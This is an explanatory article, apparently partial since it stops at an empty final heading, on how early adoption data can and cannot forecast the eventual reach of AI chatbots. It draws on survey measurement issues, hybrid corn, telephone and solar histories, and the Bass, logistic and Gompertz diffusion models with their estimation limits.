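# How well early adoption data can forecast the eventual reach of AI tools

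## What an adoption forecast tries to predict

An adoption forecast uses data on how many people already use a technology to estimate how many will use it at some later time. Adoption is the share of a stated population that meets a stated test of use, such as the share of adults who use the technology at least once a week. Reach is the share of that population that eventually uses it. For AI tools such as chatbots, it is an open question whether forecasters can predict reach from the first few years of data.

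*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. That share could eventually rise to nearly everyone, or it could level off at 60 percent. In the first case, schools, employers and regulators should expect almost as many new users as chatbots have gained so far. In the second, any large growth in AI's effects on society would have to come mostly from existing users doing more with it, or from AI that reaches people by some other route. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) treats the pace and pattern of adoption as necessary context for judging how AI will affect productivity and jobs, whether the huge investments in it can last, and which sectors it will disrupt most.

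### How many people use AI

There is no single adoption rate to predict, even for one country on one day. Allen compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) in their jobs, and about 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI.

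All three figures can be right at once. Suppose a town has ten firms, nine with five workers each and one with 155. If only the big firm has adopted AI, and 80 of its workers use it, then 10 percent of the town's firms have adopted AI, 40 percent of its workers use it, and 78 percent of its workers have an employer that has adopted it. The American economy follows a less extreme version of this pattern. Firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95 percent of all firms but employ only about 27 percent of workers, and the largest firms adopt AI most. Allen thinks this difference in whom the surveys count is probably the main reason their results differ.

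An adoption figure depends as much on what counts as use as on who is counted. In the survey of workers, 41 percent used generative AI at work, but only 35 percent had used it in the previous week and 12 percent had used it daily. Small changes in wording can also change the figure. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured share of adopters almost doubled. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that already used AI in marketing, administration or finance and could now report it. Fitting one curve to both sets of answers would therefore overstate the growth in adoption.

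Some measures of adoption count any past use, while others count only current use. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) counts a business as an "adopter" if it has ever paid for an AI service, and as a "user" only if it pays during the period being measured. When businesses in a fixed group cancel, the share of users can fall but the share of adopters cannot. A forecast of one share therefore can't be used as a forecast of the other, though headlines tend to call both "adoption".

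Forecasters also have to decide what counts as AI. Companies now build it into products that people already use, such as search engines and messaging apps, so it can spread without users deciding to adopt it. Gottfried and colleagues found that more American adults read the AI summaries above search results than use chatbots. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that some workers use AI without knowing it, and no survey question can fully correct for this.

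Finally, a share of users doesn't measure intensity, meaning how much each of them uses the tool, whether in messages, minutes or money. A firm that spends heavily on AI counts the same as one that spends little. Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, reports that in September 2026 the median American firm paying for AI spent about $16 per employee a month on it. Among the top 1 percent of payers, the median was nearly $9,600, about 600 times as much.

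### Where the figures come from

Forecasters draw on four main sources of adoption data. In surveys, researchers question a sample of people or firms and scale the answers up to the population, which tells them about non-users as well as users. Company user counts come from a firm's own records of activity on its product. For example, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports OpenAI's latest figure for its chatbot ChatGPT as more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Payment records from banks and card companies show which customers pay for AI and how much. For clickstream panels, a measurement company records the web visits of a group of people or devices and scales them up to estimate a whole population's behaviour.

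Each source has its own weakness. Survey respondents forget, guess or misread the question. Adding company counts together counts a person who uses two chatbots twice. Payment records miss everyone on a free plan. Panel data depend on who joins the panel and which activity the recording software can detect.

The disagreements can be large. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put the share of American businesses paying for AI in March 2026 at more than two and a half times the Census Bureau's survey estimate. Ramp's data leave out free use, so its figure should be too low, if anything. Either Ramp's customers are unusual or the government's survey misses a good deal of real use, and there is some support for both explanations. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cautions that Ramp's customers may be early adopters in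 general. As for the survey, Allen suggests that firms may still take the Census Bureau's question to mean only substantial use of AI.

A constant bias in a data source harms a forecast less than a bias that changes over time. If a panel always captures half of real use, its data will still show the shape of the adoption curve. But when the share it captures falls from half to a third over two years, because people have moved to an app the panel cannot record, healthy growth will look like a technology running out of new users.

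### The S-curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The classic study is of hybrid corn, which American seed producers began selling in the 1930s. It was bred by crossing selected lines and yielded some 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each state and district. Each curve summarized adoption in three numbers: when the spread began, how fast it went, and the share at which it leveled off.

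*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) describes adoption as starting slowly, speeding up until roughly the midpoint, and slowing again as it nears its final level. The point of fastest growth is the inflection point. After it, each year adds fewer new users than the year before, although the total is still rising. A company can therefore announce record user numbers every quarter while its product is well past the inflection point.

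The ceiling is the level at which adoption stops rising. According to APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026), a post from the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, growth stops either because nobody is left to reach or because the people who remain cost more to reach than they would bring in. The ceiling can be below 100 percent. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted hybrid seed on nearly all their corn land. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed paid for itself only on the better or irrigated land, the share had settled at about 30 to 60 percent.

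Griliches noted that a ceiling is "not unique or constant". Better hybrids, a better market for corn or a large change in corn acreage would move it. A fixed ceiling still fitted the data well for most districts, but he was writing after most of the spread was over, when he could already see where most of the curves levelled off. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling before that point.

The corn figures also show that reach and intensity can differ widely. Almost no farmer in Iowa planted all his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it; most began with a small part. The share of farmers who had tried the seed was therefore much higher than the share of corn land planted with it. Both were fair measures of adoption, but a forecaster in the 1930s would have drawn a different curve from each.

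### Level, date and ceiling

People who discuss the future of a technology often confuse three forecasts: how widely it will be adopted next year, when adoption will pass some threshold, and the highest level adoption will ever reach.

Next year's adoption is the easiest to predict, because most of next year's users already use the tools and recent growth is a fair guide to how many more will start. Sometimes asking firms about their plans is enough. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and Allen notes that by the end of June 2025 actual adoption was in line with what firms had said at the start of the year.

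Forecasting when adoption will reach a threshold requires getting its speed right over a longer period, and small errors in speed add up to years. On the scale Griliches used, a district that took four years to go from 12 to 88 percent hybrid seed would have taken eight at half the pace. OpenAI intended ChatGPT to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it was still just short of that in late July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). Missing the target by about seven months is some evidence about the speed of adoption, but very little about how many people will eventually use ChatGPT.

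The ceiling has no date attached, so a forecaster can get it right and the timing badly wrong, or the reverse. It also determines whether adoption will ever reach a given level, and so whether it makes sense to ask when. For example, Griliches reported a ceiling for hybrid corn in western Kansas that was below 80 percent of corn land. If that estimate was right, it made no sense to ask in 1960 which year farmers there would reach 80 percent.

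Adoption of a single technology can level off at different shares of the population, depending on what counts as adoption. The share of adults who ever use a chatbot will level off at or above the share who use one daily, and the two may level off in different decades.

### Electricity, the telephone and back-testing

Electricity and the telephone are often cited as important technologies that spread slowly. Epoch AI estimates that electricity took about four decades to go from zero to 70 percent of American households, and the telephone about six. Both figures depend on the starting date. The US Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003), which gives yearly figures from 1920 onwards, first shows more than 70 percent of households with telephone service in 1955, nearly eight decades after the telephone's invention in 1876. Similarly, the spread of AI is much faster when measured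 from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than from the earlier language models.

The first commercial power station in the United States opened in New York in 1882 with 59 customers, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Scientific American's *The Science and Art of Electricity, 1914* puts the share of wired homes at 10 percent in 1910 and 70 percent in 1930. It therefore took 28 years to wire the first tenth of homes and 20 to wire the next six tenths. In 1940 the census found electric lights in 78.7 percent of homes. Nearly every American household has electricity today, so the slowdown of the 1930s was not the top of the S-curve, although it looks like it.

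The interruption in telephone adoption lasted longer. The share of households with telephone service rose from 35.0 percent in 1920 to 41.6 percent in 1929, fell to 31.3 percent in 1933 during the Depression, and did not pass its 1929 level until 1942. By 1970 it had reached 90.5 percent.

This record is well suited to a back-test, in which a forecaster fits a model to early data only and then compares its forecast with what came later. The forecaster must also choose the technologies without using knowledge of how widely they were eventually adopted. Testing a method only on products that ended up in most homes breaks this rule. Epoch AI's trend in the speed of adoption leaves out technologies that never reached 70 percent of households in its data, a selection that Epoch AI acknowledges.

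A very crude model can show how a back-test works. It uses only the telephone figures for 1920 to 1929 and extends their average gain, about 0.7 percentage points a year, in a straight line.

| Forecast made from the 1920s data | Straight line | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Level in 1930 | 42.3% | 40.9% |
| Level in 1933 | 44.5% | 31.3% |
| First year above 50% | 1941 | 1946 |
| Ceiling | none | above 90% |

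The forecast is off by just over one percentage point for the next year and by 13 points three years after that. It predicts that adoption will reach half of all households five years earlier than it did. That is a respectable result given that a depression and a world war intervened. It was also partly luck, because the fall in adoption in the 1930s and the rush in the 1940s nearly cancelled out.

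The straight line can't help estimate the ceiling, because it has no upper limit. An S-curve has one, but a forecaster who waited until 1939 to fit it would still have had little reason to put the ceiling anywhere near 90 percent. The share of households with a telephone was 35.6 percent that year, almost exactly what it had been in 1920, and it had never risen above 42 percent in between.

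## How diffusion models turn early data into a ceiling

A diffusion model is an equation for how adoption spreads through a population. Unlike the straight line through the telephone figures, it has an upper limit, because growth depends partly on how many people have yet to adopt and stops when nobody is left. A forecaster can track how growth changes as the number of users rises, then estimate the number at which growth will reach zero. Most forecasters use the Bass, logistic or Gompertz model.

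### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass set out the best-known diffusion model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), whose odd title is a misprint. Bass assumed that the time at which someone first buys a product depends on how many others already have. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. For a person who has not, the chance of adopting in the next short stretch of time is proportional to p + qF. The share still to adopt is 1 − F, so adoption grows at the rate

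dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

and the number of users is mF, where m is the ceiling.

The coefficient p stands for outside influence, such as advertising, which matters most at launch, when there are no users to copy. The coefficient q stands for imitation, whose effect grows with the number of users. In *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010) interpret imitation broadly to include word of mouth, purchases made for status, and purchases of products such as the telephone that become more useful as more people have them.

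A high q does not prove that people copied one another. Peres and colleagues also describe a rival explanation, in which people differ in income and each buys once the price falls far enough. This can produce an S-curve without any imitation, and a Bass model might fit that curve well.

The equation has an exact solution. Dividing both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F) and integrating from F = 0 at launch gives

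(p + qF) / (1 − F) = p·e^((p + q)t)

and solving this for F gives the S-curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p + q)t))

The growth rate in a Bass model multiplies out to p + (q − p)F − qF². It is largest at the inflection point, where F = ½(1 − p/q), so growth always peaks before half of the eventual users have adopted. The peak comes at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). If p is larger than q, growth is fastest at launch and declines from then on.

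Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, though on historical data. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) compared 213 applications of such models.

### A worked example

The most cited averages are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, with time measured in years. They are usually credited to *Diffusion of New Products*, a 1995 review that Bass wrote with Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller.

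With these values, adoption starts at 3 percent of the ceiling a year, all of it due to outside influence. Imitation becomes the stronger force once qF exceeds p, which happens at 8 percent of the ceiling, just before the end of the second year. Growth peaks after ln(0.38/0.03)/0.41 = 6.2 years, when adoption has reached 46 percent of the ceiling and is rising by about 11 percent of the ceiling a year.

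| Years since launch | Share of the ceiling | Share of adults, if the ceiling is 60% | Share of adults, if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 19.9% | 29.8% |
| 6.2 (peak growth) | 46.1% | 27.6% | 41.4% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| 15 | 97.2% | 58.3% | 87.4% |

A forecaster who knew p and q in advance would need only one survey to find the ceiling. If 20 percent of adults used the product after five years, and p and q implied that adoption had reached 0.331 of its ceiling by then, the ceiling would be 20/0.331, or about 60 percent. This makes it attractive to borrow p and q from earlier products. But p commonly ranges from 0.01 to 0.03 and q from 0.3 to 0.5, so the same survey result could imply a ceiling anywhere from 47 percent of adults to an impossible 187 percent. Usually the forecaster has to estimate p,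 q and m together from the data.

### The logistic and Gompertz models

Setting p to zero turns the Bass model into the logistic model, which Griliches used for hybrid corn. For a number of users N, it is

dN/dt = qN(1 − N/m)

Growth is proportional to the number of users multiplied by the remaining gap to the ceiling. It peaks when N is exactly half of m, and the upper half of the curve mirrors the lower half:

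N(t) = m / (1 + e^(−q(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Going from 50 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes as long as going from 10 to 50 percent. Since all growth comes from imitation, a logistic curve can't start from zero users.

The Gompertz model, which began as a description of human mortality, replaces the gap with a logarithm:

dN/dt = bN·ln(m/N)

Here b sets the speed. Growth peaks when N is m/e, or about 37 percent of the ceiling, so going from 50 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 57 percent longer than going from 10 to 50 percent. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this model suitable for technologies that spread quickly at first and then meet resistance.

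The choice between these two curves can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Suppose a service is growing 40 percent a year at 20 million users and 25 percent a year at 50 million. In a logistic model, the percentage growth rate falls by the same amount for every million users added. It has fallen 15 points over 30 million users, so it will fall the remaining 25 points to zero over another 50 million, which puts the ceiling at 100 million.

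In a Gompertz model, the growth rate falls by the same amount each time the number of users multiplies by a given factor. The rate fell 15 points while users multiplied by 2.5, so it will fall the remaining 25 points to zero as they multiply by about another 4.6, which puts the ceiling at 230 million. Both curves match the two observations exactly, so we can't use those observations to choose between them.

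### Fitting a curve to data

Home solar panels in Catalonia are a good example of a full fit, because adoption there had already slowed. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet, 2026) starts with an official register of 112,086 solar installations. The register doesn't show which ones belong to households, so the paper counts every system below 10 kilowatts as residential, which leaves 102,858. The cut-off is based on separate subsidy records, in which nearly 98 percent of household systems were smaller than that.

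They then fitted the curve only from June 2016, when roughly exponential growth began, although their data go back to 2002. Many products grow slowly before they take off, and Muller and Peres point out in *Innovation Diffusion* that the Bass model leaves out this period. Dropping the early years can improve the fit, but the forecaster has to decide when takeoff happened.

Callau-Boix and colleagues then compared the logistic and Bass models. The Bass model's estimated p was indistinguishable from zero, so the two curves were practically the same. The researchers preferred the logistic because it had the lower, and therefore better, Bayesian Information Criterion (816.9, against 821.5 for Bass). This standard score combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. It measures how well a curve describes the data so far, so two curves with almost equal scores can still diverge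 later.

The usual way to find the parameters is nonlinear least squares. For a given set of values, a computer calculates the number of users the curve predicts at each date, subtracts it from the actual number, squares the difference and adds up the squares:

Σ (actual users − predicted users)²

It then adjusts the values until it can't make the total any smaller. The search can get stuck on values that are better than their neighbors but not the best overall, so running it from several starting points is sensible.

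Bass used a simpler method, which shows more directly where the ceiling comes from. In his model, the number of new users in each period is approximately

pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

so he could fit a parabola to new users plotted against existing users. The ceiling is the point at which the parabola comes back down to zero. With the average p and q and a ceiling of 100 million, the parabola is 3 + 0.35N − 0.0038N² (in millions), which equals zero when N is 100. Langrené and colleagues report that this method tends to underestimate q. Many researchers now prefer the nonlinear method, an early account of which is Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*.

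Another option is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed adoption dates most probable. Schmittlein and Mahajan proposed it for the Bass model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* (1982), where it outperformed Bass's method on eight products. It also gives approximate standard errors, but these can be misleading because the method treats each person's adoption as independent. With millions of users, they become tiny even if the curve is wrong.

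For Catalonia, the fitted ceiling was 118,600 home installations with a standard error of 1,200, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 116,200 to 121,000. That ceiling is about 15 percent above the number of home systems already installed. The paper describes the gap as only 6 percent, but its count of installed systems includes commercial ones.

The interval is narrow partly because it assumes a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. It covers the scatter of the data around the curve, but not the possibility that a new subsidy or cheaper batteries will bring in more households. It may be too narrow even if those assumptions hold. Each running total includes all the earlier ones, so a month above the curve is likely to be followed by another, and the data provide less information than the same number of independent points would. Callau-Boix and colleagues did have 16 months of data from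 after the growth peak, which they consider necessary for a good estimate.

When the data are shares of a population, the forecaster must also decide whether to cap the ceiling at 100 percent. Without a cap, the model may estimate a ceiling above 100 percent, which is impossible. But if a capped model estimates exactly 100 percent, that figure comes from the cap and is not evidence that everyone will adopt the tool.

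### Extensions to the basic models

The original Bass model does not include price. In 1994 Bass, Trichy Krishnan and Dipak Jain multiplied its growth rate by a factor that depends on percentage changes in price and advertising. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, the factor is constant and the model produces an ordinary Bass curve, which may be why that curve often fits well without price data. The forecast from a curve fitted during years of steady price cuts therefore depends on further cuts.

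The price factor can speed up or slow down adoption, but Callau-Boix and colleagues note that it does not change the ceiling. It therefore cannot represent a price cut that wins over people who would otherwise never have bought the product. Muller and Peres add that the factor responds only to changes in price, so it is the same for a product that has always been cheap as for one that has always been expensive.

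Other extensions let the ceiling itself move. Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2010), in *Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects*, studied mobile phones in five European countries as 3G networks, which offered faster data, followed the older 2G ones. They made the ceiling rise in proportion to the spread of 3G:

new ceiling = old ceiling + a × (increase in 3G penetration)

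Their estimates of *a* ran from about 0.9 in Finland to 1.2 in Italy. To test the model, they held back the last three observations for each country. Its average error was smaller than that of separate logistic curves for 2G and 3G in all five countries, but only slightly (2.7 against 3.2 percent in Finland, and 19.0 against 19.5 percent in Germany). Those averages also include the years used for fitting, so they are a poor measure of forecasting accuracy. The model also needs 3G data before it can raise the ceiling, so it is no use to a forecaster working before 3G arrives.

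John Norton and Bass had already modeled product generations in 1987. In their model, a new generation attracts new customers and also takes users from the old one. Suppose an old phone has 30 million users, and a new phone could attract all of them plus 20 million people who never wanted the old one. When the new phone has reached half its potential, it has 25 million users and the old phone has 15 million. Anyone who counted only the old phone's users would think phone use had halved, even though it had grown from 30 to 40 million.

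Norton and Bass found that their model worked best when p and q stayed the same from one generation to the next and only the market grew. If that were generally true, forecasters could reuse the old values. But Muller and Peres cite several studies that support constant values and others that contradict them. They also describe an analysis of 12 product categories in which growth after takeoff was no faster in later generations, but takeoff came sooner.

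The Bass model counts only first purchases, so it needs a different kind of change to account for repeat use. *Extended innovation diffusion models and their empirical performance on real propagation data* (Sidorov, Faizliev and colleagues, 2021) adapted the Bass, logistic and Gompertz models to allow each person to adopt more than once. The extended models suit mobile subscriptions, since one person can hold several, and they did better than the originals on subscriber data.

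People can also stop using a product. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model with a term for this. Leaving aside random fluctuations, it is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

where F is now the share of potential users who currently use the product, and μ is the rate at which users leave. Those who leave can come back later. Use stops rising when arrivals and departures balance, which happens below m. With the average p and q and a departure rate of 10 percent a year, it levels off at 76 percent of m.

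The equation with departures can be rearranged into an ordinary Bass equation with a lower ceiling and different values of p and q. A large market that many people leave can therefore produce exactly the same curve of current users as a smaller market that nobody leaves. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs separate figures on how many people quit.

### Assumptions that matter for AI

Solar panels nearly fit the basic models' assumptions. A household usually installs them once and keeps them, they do the same job every year, and the number of suitable roofs changes slowly. Chatbots differ in all these respects.

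The version of ChatGPT released in November 2022 could only exchange text, while later versions can search the web, hold spoken conversations, and write and run software. Each addition may attract people who had no use for the earlier version, so the first years of data may describe a product with a lower ceiling than today's. Norton and Bass's approach, which would treat each version as a generation, is difficult to apply because a new model often replaces the old one inside the same app, and user counts don't show who came because of the new model.

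Assuming a fixed population is reasonable for a survey of American adults over a few years, but less so for a company's worldwide user count, which can jump when the company opens its service in another country. The basic Bass model also assumes that the population is uniform and that everyone is in contact with everyone else. If office workers take up chatbots years before other groups do, total growth may slow once most office workers have adopted them, then speed up again as other groups follow. A curve fitted during the slowdown would put the ceiling not far above the number of office workers.

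The assumption that nobody leaves holds for the share of people who have ever used a chatbot, but not for weekly or daily use, which better indicate how much chatbots affect people's lives. The ceiling for weekly use depends on both how many people might try the product and how many users leave. With the average p and q, cutting the departure rate from 20 to 10 percent a year would raise the ceiling from 54 to 76 percent of potential users.

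## Why the ceiling is hard to estimate before growth slows

Forecasters estimate the ceiling from how growth slows as more people adopt the technology. Early on, growth has barely slowed, so the data contain almost no information about the ceiling.

Dividing the logistic equation by the number of users N gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/N)·dN/dt = q(1 − N/m)

The ceiling m appears only in the fraction N/m. While N is small, that fraction is close to zero and the curve is almost an exponential, which has no ceiling. If q is 1 a year and 2 percent of adults use a product, the growth rate is 0.95 a year with a ceiling of 40 percent and 0.98 with a ceiling of 90 percent. Few surveys could detect that difference. According to *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020), forecasters can likewise estimate the final number of infections only once the data noticeably depart from an exponential.

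### Two ceilings with the same early data

Two hypothetical products each start with 1 percent of adults and a growth rate of 1 a year. One will level off at 40 percent and the other at 90 percent. The first two columns of figures below show their adoption.

| Years | Ceiling 40%, growth rate 1 | Ceiling 90%, growth rate 1 | Ceiling 90%, growth rate 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
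| 1 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 16.6% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 39.0% |

Suppose also that each year's survey can be off by about two points. After two years the products are half a point apart, which is too small a difference for the survey to detect. After three years the gap is three points, and a reading of 15 percent would fit either product. The gap is unmistakable only in the fourth year, when it reaches 11 points. By then the product with the lower ceiling is already more than halfway to it.

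Forecasting is harder than this comparison suggests, because the comparison assumes that the forecaster knows the starting level and the growth rate. Normally the forecaster has to estimate both from the same data as the ceiling. The last column shows a product that also has a ceiling of 90 percent but starts slightly higher and grows more slowly. For four years it stays within 0.7 percentage points of the product with the 40 percent ceiling. The two separate clearly only in the fifth year, when the product with the lower ceiling is almost four fifths of the way to it.

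Early adoption data are right-censored, meaning they stop before adoption has reached its ceiling. They therefore hold too little information to separate the ceiling from the growth rate, a problem called ill-conditioning. Very different estimates of the ceiling fit the data almost equally well, because a lower growth rate can offset a higher ceiling.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) tested logistic growth with data from only the early and middle stages and found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings, although a computer will still find a best fit to such data. With perfectly accurate data, three observations would be enough to determine a logistic curve exactly.

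Even perfect data would not be enough if the forecaster didn't know the shape of the curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half the ceiling and slow down only after that. Observations from the first half could not reveal the ceiling, however many there were. Real adoption is unlikely to follow such a curve exactly, but early data can be similarly uninformative when the first adopters differ from everyone else. In one of the paper's simulations of a contagion, a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Two versions with very different values for these traits produced the same curve for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

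Sandberg and colleagues also tested how knowing the growth rate affects estimates of the ceiling. They generated 500 sets of five noisy observations from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all taken before the inflection point. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. Both averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because it began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the middle of that range was the true ceiling. Individual estimates were also much less certain than the averages.

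### How estimates drift as data arrive

In published fits of the Bass model, the estimated ceiling was often suspiciously close to the number of people who had adopted by the last date in the data. When researchers added later observations, the estimated imitation coefficient q tended to fall, and higher ceiling estimates usually came with lower estimates of q.

*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examined this pattern in 12 innovations by refitting the model as the data grew. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent, q fell by 10 percent and p rose by 15 percent.

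A forecaster who put the ceiling at 40 percent of adults when 20 percent had adopted would typically raise it to 42 percent when adoption reached 22 percent. If the estimate kept rising by 5 percent for every 10 percent increase in adoption, it would reach 57 percent by the time adoption had doubled to 40 percent. Each forecast would have looked reasonable when it was made, because it put the ceiling some way above current adoption.

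Ill-conditioning alone can produce this drift in the estimates, even if the Bass model is right for the products and their markets aren't growing. Van den Bulte and Lilien tested this by generating artificial data from the Bass model and adding noise, so the model was correct by construction. The estimates still drifted by about the same amounts as in the real data.

In the simulation, under conditions like those of real marketing data, estimates of the ceiling and p could be 20 percent too low, and estimates of q 30 percent too high. A true ceiling of 60 percent of adults would then be estimated at 48 percent. The size of the error depended on how noisy the data were, how many observations there were, and how far adoption still was from its ceiling.

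Ill-conditioning may not have been the only cause of drift in the 12 real cases. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that population growth, economic and marketing conditions, and differences among adopters could also have produced it. When they added such factors to the model for six innovations, the estimates became less stable, because a forecaster has to estimate every extra parameter from the same few data points. They concluded that the problems were large enough to make long-term prediction with Bass-type models doubtful.

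In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found that the estimated ceiling can drift up or down as data are added, depending on the skew of the true curve, meaning how lopsided adoption is around its peak. The estimate fell when adoption was more skewed to the right than a Bass curve, a pattern they link to greater variety among adopters, and rose when adoption was more skewed to the left. This is a reason not to raise every early estimate by a fixed proportion, such as a fifth.

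They refitted the Bass model to 12 sets of adoption data. Between the first fit and the last, the estimated ceiling rose in seven of them and fell in five. These are some of the larger movements, with one steadier case, color television, for comparison:

| Innovation | Period of peak sales | Periods of data, first and last fit | Estimated ceiling, first and last fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners (half-years) | 9 | 11 and 18 | 29.5% and 40.9% |
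| Clothes dryers (years) | 21 | 25 and 29 | 22.9% and 27.8% |
| Color television (years) | 5 | 12 and 17 | 90.0% and 95.2% |
| Air conditioners (years) | 31 | 32 and 35 | 28.6% and 22.5% |
| Ultrasound (years) | 10.5 | 11 and 14 | 100% and 80.1% |

In simulations where the fitted model was correct, the estimated ceiling drifted upward, as it had for Van den Bulte and Lilien. The downward drift came from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. Forecasters can measure the curve's skew only after seeing a good part of it on both sides of the peak, so they can't tell from early data which way to correct the estimate.

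Bemmaor and Lee also tested a more flexible model that allows for different degrees of skew in the adoption curve. On the real data, its average error was 8 percent smaller than the Bass model's for forecasts one period ahead, but 17 percent larger for forecasts three periods ahead. These averages combine very different products, and CT scanners contribute much of the error. Still, they fit the earlier finding that extra parameters can help describe current adoption but make long-range forecasts worse.

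### The best possible forecast

Better statistical methods can reduce some of these errors, but only up to a limit. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) calculated the smallest error that any unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average) could achieve. They assumed ideal conditions: the Bass model is exactly true, the forecaster sees every adoption as it happens, and only the ceiling is unknown.

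Under these conditions, the information that each new adoption provides about the ceiling grows with the square of the number of earlier adopters. The 1,000th adopter is about 100 times as informative as the 100th, because the slowing caused by a shrinking pool of non-users is ten times as large. Adding up the information from the first N adopters gives a lower limit on the expected squared error, measured relative to the square of the ceiling:

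relative squared error ≥ about 3m²/N³

When a product has fewer than about m^(2/3) users, where m is the ceiling, the typical error in an estimate of the ceiling is larger than the ceiling itself. For a product that will eventually have a million users, that threshold is 10,000 users, or 1 percent of the ceiling.

Exponential growth takes a long time to reach even one percent of a product's eventual users. Growing from one user to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, and growing from one to a million takes six. A forecaster who needs one percent adoption therefore has to wait about two thirds of the time until growth peaks. That fraction applies to products that spread almost entirely by imitation. It is smaller when outside influence is stronger, because adoption doesn't have to build up from a handful of users.

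Real forecasters have less data and imperfect models, so they should expect to wait longer. Baek and colleagues tested this on records of visits to American doctors for flu-like illness, using an epidemic model closely related to the Bass model. Its equivalent of the ceiling is the unknown number of people whom the outbreak could infect and the records would include. Two thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of peak infections were wrong by more than 50 percent. At the peak, about 40 percent of forecasts were still wrong by that much.

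The researchers then gave the model the population size estimated from the whole season. With it, almost 90 percent of the forecasts were within 50 percent of the truth by the two-thirds point, so nearly all the difficulty had come from not knowing the population size. This is encouraging for a forecaster who has a good estimate of the ceiling from another source, but it also means that fitting the early curve more carefully won't help much.

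### Epidemics

Other studies of epidemics have found the same contrast between growth rates and final totals. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) simulated an outbreak and measured how much a researcher could learn from the daily case counts as they accumulated. Five days of data made the true growth rate more than 25 times as probable as before. The outbreak's final size, which corresponds to the ceiling, remained uncertain for much longer. Slow or mild outbreaks were generally harder to learn from, even though they provided more days of data before the peak.

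The COVID-19 epidemic in Spain shows how badly this problem can affect a forecast. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, fitted a model that included lockdowns to the number of active cases up to March 29, 2020. The model matched those data well, but its 95 percent range for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak.

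Active cases peaked around April 18. Spain had tightened its lockdown on March 30, the day after the data ended, so the date of the peak doesn't show that the 26 percent was wrong. A forecast from early data assumes that the conditions of those weeks will continue.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with artificial data that contained no errors. The range of possible futures still widened quickly, because small differences in the fitted parameters grew into large differences in the number of cases.

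Technology adoption is likely to change direction less abruptly than an epidemic. Infected people recover, but many people who take up a useful tool keep using it, and governments rarely impose or lift anything like a lockdown on a consumer product. Price cuts, new features and new rules can still change the pace of adoption.

### When a pause looks like a ceiling

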